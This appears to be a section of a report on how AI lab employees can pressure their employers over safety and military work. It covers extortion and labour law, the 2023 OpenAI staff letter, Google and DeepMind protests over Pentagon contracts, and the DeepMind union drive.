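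Section 518 of California's Penal Code defines extortion as obtaining property or "other consideration" through the wrongful use of force or fear. Under section 519, this includes fear caused by a threat to accuse someone of a crime or to expose a secret. The threat can be extortion even if the accusation is true. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a lawyer's conduct was extortion as a matter of law because he had demanded money from the entertainer Michael Flatley and threatened to publicise a rape accusation and report unrelated offences. Section 873 of Title 18 similarly makes it a federal crime to demand money or another "valuable thing" in return for not reporting a violation of federal law.

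An insider who asks for cash, shares or a better job in return for silence is therefore in serious legal danger. The danger is much less certain for one who demands only a safety test or a delayed release. *Sekhar v. United States* (2013) concerned a man accused of threatening to reveal an official's alleged affair unless the official recommended an investment. The US Supreme Court held that this was not extortion under the Hobbs Act, the main federal statute, because a recommendation is not property that one person can obtain from another. A decision to delay a model looks similar to a recommendation in this respect.

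California's statute may reach further, because it defines consideration as "anything of value", and a prosecutor could argue that the delay was valuable to the person who demanded it. New York also has a separate crime of coercion, section 135.60 of its Penal Law, which covers forcing someone to act by threatening to expose a damaging secret, even if no property changes hands. If the threat was to bring a criminal charge, section 135.75 provides a defence for a person who reasonably believed the charge was true and wanted only to have the wrong put right. Courts do not appear to have decided how any of these laws apply to an AI lab employee who demands a safety measure.

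The risk to the employee probably depends a great deal on how the demand relates to the secret. An employee who says "I think this breaks the framework, and I am going to report it" makes no demand and runs the least risk. One who says "Run the missing test, or I will report that you skipped it" is asking the company only to correct the fault. Saying "Drop the military contract, or I will report the skipped test" is more dangerous, because the employee is using the secret to get something unrelated. This roughly matches bargaining theory, which predicts that a threat to disclose works best when the concession removes the reason to disclose.

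Some whistleblower laws protect threats as well as disclosures. New York and Illinois forbid retaliation against employees who threaten to make a protected report. California's general law covers an employee whom the employer believes "may disclose" a violation, but the part of SB 53 that covers dangers that break no law has no such wording. These laws restrict employers but don't give employees immunity from prosecution, and they don't protect a threat to call a reporter.

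### What contracts do to a threat

Nearly all lab employees promise to keep their employer's information confidential, and some also accept a non-disparagement clause. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* quotes a 2024 open letter in which AI lab staff complained that such agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. A company cannot use these terms to stop a report that SB 53 or the SEC's rule protects. Outside those protections, it may be able to sue an employee who goes to the press.

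As a result, executives have more reason to believe a threat to tell a regulator than a threat to tell the public. The threat to go public may frighten them more, but they know the insider could be sued for carrying it out. In the bargaining model, confidentiality duties lower *p*, the chance that the insider acts, for the disclosures that would often harm the company most.

Share terms can also discourage insiders from speaking out. People who resign generally lose their unvested shares, and some contracts also let the company cancel vested shares or prevent their sale. Suppose a former employee holds $4 million of vested shares and thinks there is a 25 percent chance of losing them all for criticising the company. The expected cost of speaking out is then $1 million, before legal fees. Few people want to risk their savings on a test case, even if a court would probably strike down the clause.

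Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign OpenAI's lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The risk probably made his warning more convincing, as with people who resign just before their shares vest.

Restrictive terms can also hurt the employer. California law limits clauses that stop departing staff from discussing unlawful acts at work, and in 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, ruled against broad gag clauses in severance agreements. If a lab threatens to enforce such a clause, the insider gains a second complaint, which may be easier to prove than the original one.

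### What the law protects when employees act together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 separately protects "concerted activity", in which employees act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a recognised union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop. The usual remedy is reinstatement with back pay, though a case can take years.

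The exact scope of the right changes as presidents appoint new Board members. In 2023, the Board broadened its definition of concerted activity, rolling back a 2019 decision (OnLabor, 2023).

The main difficulty for AI safety campaigns is showing a link to working conditions. Staff who demand better protection for whistleblowers, or more people on an overworked safety team, have a good argument that the dispute concerns their jobs, but staff who say that a model endangers the public have a weaker one. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their dispute with the station over a new labour contract. Lab employees who criticise a model in public would be wise to say how the issue affects their own work.

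The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct others on the company's behalf. It also excludes managers who set company policy. Some of the senior researchers with the most bargaining power may therefore have the least protection. Job title alone does not determine who is excluded, so a technical lead with no real authority over colleagues may still be covered.

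Employees who strike over pay or conditions legally remain employees, but under *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938) the company may hire permanent replacements, and the strikers must then wait for a suitable vacancy. Employees who strike over an unfair labour practice, such as the illegal dismissal of an organiser, can get their jobs back. The National Labor Relations Act usually does not protect employees who repeatedly refuse particular tasks while drawing their salary. This is a serious problem for researchers who want to keep working but refuse to work on one model.

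### The proposal to organise lab staff

In November 2026 Scott Alexander proposed that lab employees build organisations around these rights, with or without forming a legally recognised union. Two people could start one, and could call it a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. He suggested starting with the prospect that AI will automate researchers' own jobs, which is clearly about working conditions and might attract colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe. The group could then ask for outside auditors, information about how the company divides its computing power, or fair procedures before dismissals. It could also publicly hold executives to their promises, which would make honest executives more credible.

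The boldest part of the plan is coordination between employee groups at different labs. Suppose OpenAI's leaders tell researchers to build a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and argue that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. The employee group at OpenAI could ask the one at Anthropic whether its members would strike if Anthropic tried to build it. If both groups refused to do the work, neither company would need to fear the other getting ahead. Meta or DeepSeek could still build the design, as Alexander acknowledges, but the agreement might become a standard that other labs or governments adopt.

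Alexander argues that such an agreement would face less antitrust scrutiny than one between companies. This matters because the labs feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down, according to two people with knowledge of the matter cited by The Irish Times. *Cartels With Benefits* (2026), published by Truth on the Market, explains that Congress created an exemption for labour after courts applied the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, to strikes and boycotts.

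The exemption has limits that make the plan legally risky. Since a 1941 Supreme Court decision, it has protected unions that act in their own interest and do not combine with non-labour groups. In 1945 the Court denied it to an electricians' union that had joined with employers to keep competitors out of the market. Two groups of employees that both refused work because they feared for their jobs would have a reasonable defence. If executives quietly encouraged the deal because they wanted the slowdown themselves, it would look much more like an agreement between the companies. Alexander concedes that the example may be borderline legal, but thinks the publicity would be worth a long court case.

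Alexander's argument doesn't rely much on legal protection. Employees can strike over an issue unrelated to their working conditions, and the company may legally fire them for it, but Alexander expects the scarcity of top researchers to deter the company from doing so. Staff who are easier to replace would need legal protection most.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already works on some of this. The Irish Times reports that it started informally, to strengthen safeguards and give staff a joint way to make companies keep their safety promises. By November, Alexander wrote, it was supporting employees who wanted to organise and investigating possible models for doing so. It is too new to judge by its results. The closest precedent for a union is at Google DeepMind, though under different labour law. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* describes how the company's British staff voted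 to unionise in May 2026.

*What if AI safety employees unionised*, a post on LessWrong, gives several practical objections to unionising. A US employer must bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and conditions, but not over its basic business strategy. Many researchers hold a lot of unvested shares, and many others are on work visas and might have to leave the country if they lost their jobs. The writer later became more hopeful after reading a reply by the labour lawyer Matt Bruenig. A commenter added that unions in other industries have negotiated answers to some of these problems, including strike funds, immigration clauses and vesting that continues during a strike. Lab employees would not have these protections until their union had negotiated them.

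The post's preferred option is a joint pledge to resign if the company crosses a stated red line. A third party would keep the names secret and tell the employer only how many people had signed. This is close to the conditional pledge described earlier. The red line has to be precise to be credible, but the company can then go right up to it without triggering resignations. Non-profits could offer jobs to signers on visas, and some are exempt from the annual cap on new H-1B work visas. But the jobs would have to be real, and the signers might all need them in the same week.

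Other critics doubt that organised staff would choose caution. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* compares AI workers to members of fossil fuel unions, and expects them to want their employers to commercialise aggressively. Employees who own shares have even more reason to want this. Alexander's plan avoids part of this problem, because a small group of worried researchers can act without winning a majority vote. But that group would speak for fewer people, and executives could point that out.

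Another commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* warns that if safety-minded staff become known for slowing the company down, recruiters will start to screen them out. Federal labour law forbids employers to reject applicants for union activity but not for worrying about AI, and a rejected applicant would find it hard to prove which was the reason.

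## The OpenAI staff threat to resign in November 2023

Employee organisations at AI labs are too new to judge, but OpenAI's staff acted together without one in November 2023. They threatened to quit unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and they got most of what they wanted within two days. They were not asking the board to be more cautious.

Much of what outsiders know about the events of November 2023 comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in spring 2026. The jury found for the defendants because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle who was right in 2023. But testimony and private messages from the case correct some early accounts.

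### From the dismissal to the return

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its duty was to the company's mission rather than to investors. On 16 November four directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever had sent the other three a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive.

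Toner said soon afterwards that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). The two issues overlapped because the directors thought Altman had misled them about safety procedures, among other things, and was resisting their oversight.

At noon on Friday, the board told Altman that he was fired and published a brief statement. GeekWire found from more than 200 court documents that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned only a few minutes before Altman did. At a staff meeting that afternoon, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether this was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript reported by Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues. By that night, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of research had resigned. A Microsoft executive wrote that a "whole horde" of employees were telling Altman and Brockman that they would resign too.

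On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary for Altman and anyone who followed him. By 8:25 that evening, they had the papers ready to file on Monday morning. Investors were pressing for Altman's return. The directors looked for an alternative, and Sutskever later testified that they discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

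On Sunday, the board said it stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of the team. Microsoft soon extended the offer to all of OpenAI's staff. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages overnight. When Altman asked whether it was time to send the board a letter from the employees, Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

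The staff sent the letter anyway on Monday, with Murati as its first signatory. They wrote that they might leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. They also asked for two new independent directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, according to Mobile World Live. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) recorded about 500 signatures at the outset, and The Decoder (2023) gave later counts of about 650 and then 730. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97 percent) had signed, including Sutskever, who had publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the other three directors were still refusing to resign.

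On Tuesday, the directors negotiated over who would replace them, while Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella and other Microsoft executives. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board of Taylor, D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers.

### What the staff won

It is unusually easy to check whether the board met the staff's demand, and it mostly did. Altman got his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left. But the fourth, D'Angelo, stayed, Hurd was not appointed, and Altman and Brockman returned without seats on the board. Altman also accepted an outside investigation. In March 2024 the investigators found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

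By giving way, the directors lost their seats and their control over a company they thought Altman had misled them about. The company itself lost very little, because customers, investors and staff all expected OpenAI to be worth more with Altman than without him. In the other disputes this report considers, the person refusing employees' demands is usually an executive protecting revenue or a launch date. Here the directors were defending their authority, and revenue was a reason to give way.

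The threatened resignations would have left OpenAI with almost no staff. The research scientist Noam Brown wrote on X that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

### Why the directors believed it

*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Toner, a target of the threat, testified under oath that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats that they would leave en masse".

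Microsoft's offer removed most of the usual reasons to doubt a threat to quit. Employees would not have to look for work one by one, and they could keep their colleagues, managers and line of research. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing them would cost roughly $25 billion, including an amount to match their unvested shares. That averages about $32 million per employee, though senior people would presumably have received far more than the rest. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes how Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, was also recruiting OpenAI's staff.

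Near-unanimity mattered because the board would have had almost nobody left to run the company with. A lab that loses thirty researchers can ask the others to cover for them, but if 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had left, too few would have remained to train replacements. A merger with Anthropic was the only plan that might have supplied both new leadership and experienced researchers. It might have needed Microsoft's consent, since a 2019 OpenAI memo gave investors, of which Microsoft was by far the largest, approval rights over mergers.

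The directors also had little time. Nadella testified that he worried about recruiters luring away OpenAI's employees. On Monday morning Murati asked him for a public statement of support so that researchers would not go to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind or Musk's company xAI. Each day of delay made it more likely that some employees would accept other offers and not come back, whatever the board decided later.

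Microsoft's offer probably also changed what the board stood to lose. The staff complained in their letter that when executives warned of a collapse, the board replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Directors who believe this would see little loss in a collapse, so *L* in the bargaining model is small and even a certain walkout would not justify a concession. But if everyone moved to Microsoft, the same people would build the same technology at an ordinary company, with no non-profit above them. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, which fits this explanation. The staff wanted little besides Altman's return, so the directors could expect most of them to stay once he was back, which made *q* low.

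### Whether Microsoft and the investors decided the outcome

Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft helped engineer a "coup" against the board. There is some support for a milder version of this claim. Microsoft created a place for staff to go, and WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that its executives discussed 14 possible directors and opposed at least two. Nadella told the court that he objected to the two because of their ties to competitors, that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored those views. Taylor, who now chairs the board, testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones.

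Neither Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, nor the other investors could vote the directors out. The investors had pressed for Altman's return all weekend, but on Sunday the directors hired Shear instead. Investor pressure had therefore already failed once before the staff signed their threat to resign.

It is hard to say more than that, because Microsoft's offer and the letter came within hours of each other and each depended on the other. Nadella testified that he made the offer because employees were planning to leave en masse, and the offer made their threat more believable. Microsoft needed the staff to fill its subsidiary. If Microsoft had made no offer, the staff could still have followed Altman to a new company or joined competitors, but they would have had less reason to expect their pay to continue, and the board would have had more reason to wait.

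Toner, one of the directors, said an OpenAI lawyer had told her she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign and the company fell apart. The staff's threat persuaded Sutskever before it persuaded the other directors. He later testified that he signed the staff letter to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). When he changed sides, the board lost the support of its only member who worked at the company. Early on Monday, Murati told a Microsoft executive that the board was close to resigning because Sutskever had signed.

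### Whether the signatures were sincere

The list of signatures grew from about 500 names to 747 in a day, which fits a threshold model, where people join because others already have. We can't infer from this how many would have left. In December 2023, current and former employees told Business Insider that some colleagues had felt pressure to sign and that joining Microsoft was largely a bluff, according to Wccftech. This is easy to believe, because by Monday afternoon Altman's return looked possible, and nobody would want to be one of two dozen people who had declined to ask for it.

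The organisers were also not ordinary employees. Altman, whom the letter was meant to reinstate, had discussed its timing with Murati the night before it went out, though it looked at first like a spontaneous revolt. Murati had also given Sutskever much of the material used against Altman, and most of the staff seem not to have known this. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had defended the dismissal to her own teams, far fewer people might have signed.

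So the count of 747 probably overstates how many were ready to go. But the directors didn't need to believe that everyone would leave to take the threat seriously. If only a third had left, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people, including most of its leaders. Staff who disliked Microsoft may still have meant the threat. Most of the staff would have preferred to stay at OpenAI under Altman, but the strength of the threat depended on whether they preferred Microsoft under Altman to OpenAI without him, and the interviews don't show which they preferred.

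OpenAI employees' shares gave them a strong reason to oppose Altman's removal. They were selling shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and they had not yet been paid. Fortune (2023) wrote that the deal was "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. The typical equity package was worth about $2 million over four years, according to a summary of the Business Insider article by Best of AI, and some staff doubted Microsoft's verbal promise to match what they had.

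Unvested shares normally discourage people from quitting. But Altman's dismissal had put the employees' shares at risk, so staying quietly at work would no longer protect them. Their only hope of saving the share sale was to get Altman back, and threatening to leave was the quickest way to do that.

Money may not have been everyone's motive. Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. A court report copied by Sarkari Forms quotes her as saying that Altman's return seemed the best way to stop the company falling apart. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, testified that he had not been worried about losing it. Loyalty, fear for the company, concern about safety and the share sale all led people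 to sign, and nobody can now tell how much each mattered.

### The people who did not sign

At most a few dozen employees did not sign the letter. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names four who appear not to have signed: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. All four worked on safety or policy. Leike still called on the board to resign, so not signing did not always mean supporting the directors.

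By the middle of May 2024 all four had left. OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and the others resigned. Kokotajlo and Leike both said they had lost confidence in how the company was run, which would explain both why they didn't sign and why they resigned, so their departures shouldn't be read as punishment for not signing. People who signed also left, Sutskever in May 2024 and Murati later that year.

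The board's defeat may still have made the position of safety staff worse. The directors had been the only group at OpenAI with the legal power to overrule Altman, and employees could take serious concerns to them. After November, everyone at the company knew that the last directors who tried to use that power had been defeated.

### What it means for a safety demand

Some people take the episode as proof that staff can dictate terms to a lab. The board had complete legal authority over OpenAI and firmly believed it was right, yet it lost in five days. A lab can't train a model with 23 people. If 97 percent of researchers at any lab refused to work until the company ran a certain test, the chief executive would be as helpless as the directors were.

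Others think the episode shows only that staff win when they want what investors want. Microsoft, the other investors, the senior executives and the employees' own financial interests were all on one side, and three outside directors were on the other. On this view, the staff helped investors overpower a non-profit rather than overpowering investors themselves.

The second reading is better supported, but the case can't prove it because nobody has seen what the same staff would have done at their own expense. The case shows only that a nearly united workforce with jobs available elsewhere can defeat people who have every formal power over it. Staff who demanded that a model be delayed would lack most of the advantages that OpenAI's staff had in 2023.

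| | Reinstating Altman, 2023 | Delaying a model over safety |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere to go | Jobs for everyone at Microsoft, under the same leaders | Rivals may hire individuals, but have little reason to take in a whole team that wants to slow down |
| Agreement among staff | 97 percent signed | Staff disagree about the danger |
| Senior executives | Organised and signed the letter | Usually the people refusing |
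| Investors | Wanted the same result | Would probably lose money |
| Employees' shares | Worth more if the threat succeeded | Probably worth less, at least at first |

Safety campaigners could reproduce some of these conditions on a smaller scale. Microsoft's offer worked because it covered everyone and was in place before most people had to decide. A charity or a government institute could make a standing offer to employ any of a lab's researchers who resign over a skipped safety test. Matching the pay of ten people who each earn $10 million a year would cost $100 million annually, which a few donors could afford, but most researchers who would resign on principle would presumably accept less. Winning over a senior executive early would also help, since colleagues could see from Murati's name at the top of the letter that signing was safe.

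Safety campaigners may also need to worry about employees using this leverage against them. OpenAI's foundation can still halt a release through its Safety and Security Committee, but directors considering this have to ask how many employees would follow an angry chief executive to another company, and whether a competitor has already prepared to hire them. The directors would be more likely to succeed if they explained their reasons. Sutskever testified that the board had rushed the dismissal and was inexperienced, and the staff wrote in their letter that they had never received a clear explanation. With a share sale two weeks from closing, employees might have signed even if they had seen the evidence, but the directors never showed it to them.

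## Employee campaigns over military work, 2018 to 2026

Campaigns against military contracts resemble a safety dispute more closely than the OpenAI revolt does, because the employees are asking their company to give up revenue. Google employees won the first large campaign in 2018. Employees at Google and OpenAI have made similar demands several times since, and have usually won less.

### Project Maven

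Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to detect objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. Many Google employees learned of this only in early 2018, through internal discussions that Gizmodo reported in March. They wrote an open letter, questioned executives at company meetings and, as Andrias recounts, set up an online group to discuss how to protest.

About 4,000 Google employees signed an internal petition and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The signers were roughly 5 percent of the workforce. Google let the contract expire in March 2019. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

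The contract was worth only a few million dollars, and losing the 12 employees may have cost about as much. If each earned $300,000, the loss would be between $2.3 million and $10 million, based on replacement costs that Jäger and colleagues estimated for German firms. Google also had reason to fear more resignations. The principles may have been a larger concession than the contract. Alex Turner, a research scientist who later resigned over another military deal, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that they led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later in 2018. Google said at the time that it also lacked some of the required government certifications.

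Palantir took over the Maven work, and Google gradually returned to the defence business. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Google needed nobody's consent to do this because the promise was company policy rather than a contract. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and cited global competition for leadership in AI. By March 2026 Google had made AI agents available to the Pentagon's three million staff for unclassified work.

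### Dismissals and unanswered petitions in 2024

In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. Google fired 28 employees who had taken part in protests, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). The company said the employees had disrupted its offices and obstructed colleagues.

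The next month, 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter urging the company to give up military contracts. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* puts them at about 5 percent of the staff. A similar share of a much larger workforce had signed over Maven. The press did not learn of the DeepMind letter until August. A DeepMind developer later told The National that management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and had answered questions at staff meetings with replies from the communications team.

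A DeepMind engineer in London handed out flyers about Google's work for Israel and urged colleagues to unionise. He has since brought a claim for unfair dismissal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Google disputes his account and concluded after meetings with him that he had resigned, which he denies.

### Anthropic's refusal and the joint letter

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and was the first of the labs cleared for classified systems (OPB, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, 2026). It insisted that its models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that decide to strike without direct human oversight.

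Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop these limits, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. The government then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court, and according to Turner, a judge called the label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

Anthropic's employees supported Amodei. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested that his stance could also help the company recruit idealistic engineers. Fortune (2026) noted that some outside commentators thought employees would resign if he gave way, but this was speculation. Amodei seems to have wanted the same thing as the staff, so his refusal is weak evidence that they had leverage over him. Still, some employees would probably have left if he had backed down, and he had reason to take that into account.

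Employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic, a competitor, in an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their own companies' leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures early on. The total later reached nearly 900, about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI. The signers were trying to solve a coordination problem, since a company that refused alone could expect the Pentagon to go to a competitor.

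OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government acted against Anthropic.

### What OpenAI changed

Sam Altman had said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits, and he maintained that OpenAI's agreement respected them. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, but OpenAI would provide its models only through the cloud and run its own safety software, which it said would let it check for violations.

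Many OpenAI employees were unconvinced. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote on X that he did not think the deal was worth it. Others wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to concerned staff. Customers protested too, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store chart.

On 2 March OpenAI announced additional terms in an update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The new terms barred the Pentagon from using OpenAI's tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Altman told staff that the company should not have rushed and that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

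These changes were a concession that went beyond what US law required, since government agencies can legally buy phone location records and similar data. Anthropic had reportedly sought protection against such purchases before its own talks collapsed. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, considered the new surveillance terms a significant improvement but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had offered no proof that its limits would hold.

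It is hard to say how much of the change was due to employees, because customers were leaving at the same time. The concession was also small, because OpenAI kept the contract and the Pentagon had already said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans.

Employees gained no control over military uses. At a staff meeting on 3 March, Altman told employees that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a source quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the controversy, Fortune (2026) reported.

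### Google's classified contract

Google was negotiating with the Pentagon too. In March, Google and OpenAI employees, acting in a personal capacity, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They included Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. A New York Times report that Turner quotes described Pentagon officials as reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven and might back out again. The brief had added to their concerns. The protests had therefore made Google a less attractive supplier, though they had not changed its policy.

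Turner had recruited Dean and nearly half of the Google signers. He did not expect Google to care if 100 research engineers quit, but he thought Dean, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, could stop the deal by threatening to leave. Turner avoided relying on a larger group of senior people because the company could break it up by offering some of them retention bonuses.

Turner prepared as bargaining theory would recommend. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act, and several senior employees signalled that they would support him. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body, so that Dean could ask for something specific instead of accepting a vague promise. The two had lunch on 17 March, but Dean did not take up the suggestion that he head the review body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy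 staff, but they never gave him an assessment of it.

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified military work. They included over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google could not monitor its models on classified networks, which are not connected to the public internet.

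Google signed anyway and did not announce the contract to its staff. Turner learned of it from a group chat just before midnight. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the company told employees in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures.

The contract states that the Pentagon "should not" use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan this was not enforceable. Bullock reads the contract as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. Google's employees thus ended up with weaker protections than OpenAI's, although many more of them had signed letters.

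Turner left on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, also resigned. He told Business Insider, in *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), that he did not depend on the salary because he was a tenured academic, but that many colleagues did. Turner knew of nobody else who had left over the deal by then.

No public evidence connects Dean's departure in August to the Pentagon contract. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign over the contract, because it would otherwise have contained some binding limits. This assumes that Google would have given in to such a threat, but Google may have decided that losing Dean would harm it less than defying the Pentagon.

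Internal objections can still stop some projects. Turner acknowledges that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. The dispute may also have hurt the company gradually. In August, DeepMind employees told Fortune (2026) about a difficult year of delayed models, departures and conflict over defence contracts.

### The DeepMind union drive

DeepMind employees in London began to organise after Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025. In May 2026, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there backed a request for union recognition. Staff outside the union were not part of the vote. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage.

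Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to meet through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. A union official later said that managers had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "box-ticking". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

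On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) notes that Google would have to respect the result. There was no result by 1 December, but Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected a vote soon and put the number of employees covered at 1,200. Kelly (2026) reports in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* that Google has given a third union, Prospect, access to its British employees.

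The organisers want Google to abandon its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries, and want employees to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Google says a union could bargain over pay, hours and holiday, but not over which contracts the company accepts. So even if the union wins the ballot, it may need to strike to influence military work. One employee told The National that members would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini. This could hurt Google more than a few resignations would, unless teams in California could take over the work.

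The campaign may already have produced one concession. Sofia Liguori, a researcher involved in the union drive, resigned over military work and revealed that DeepMind's contracts forbid staff from ever disparaging the company. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the union, reports that Google is looking to amend this clause. Current employees think the publicity has made managers more cautious about opposing the union.

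### How the campaigns compare

Google had about 85,000 employees at the time of the Maven letter. It had more than 180,000 in 2026, according to AI Productivity's *600 Google Employees, Including Senior Leaders, Demand Pentagon AI Block*. The percentages in the table are approximate.

| Campaign | Demand | Signatures | Share of workforce | Contract value | Employer's answer | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
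| Google, Maven, 2018 | End the contract | 4,000 | 5% | A few million dollars | Let it expire and made a weapons pledge | Google removed the pledge in 2025 |
| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | End the contract with Israel | Sit-ins, not a petition | Unknown | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | Kept the contract and fired 28 people | No concession |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | Give up military contracts | 200 | 5% of DeepMind | Several contracts | Kept them | No concession |
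| Joint letter at OpenAI, 2026 | Refuse surveillance and autonomous killing | 100 | A few percent at most | Not public | Signed, then tightened the surveillance terms | Hard for outsiders to check |
| Joint letter at Google, 2026 | Same | 800 | 0.4% | Not public | Signed in April with non-binding limits | No binding concession |
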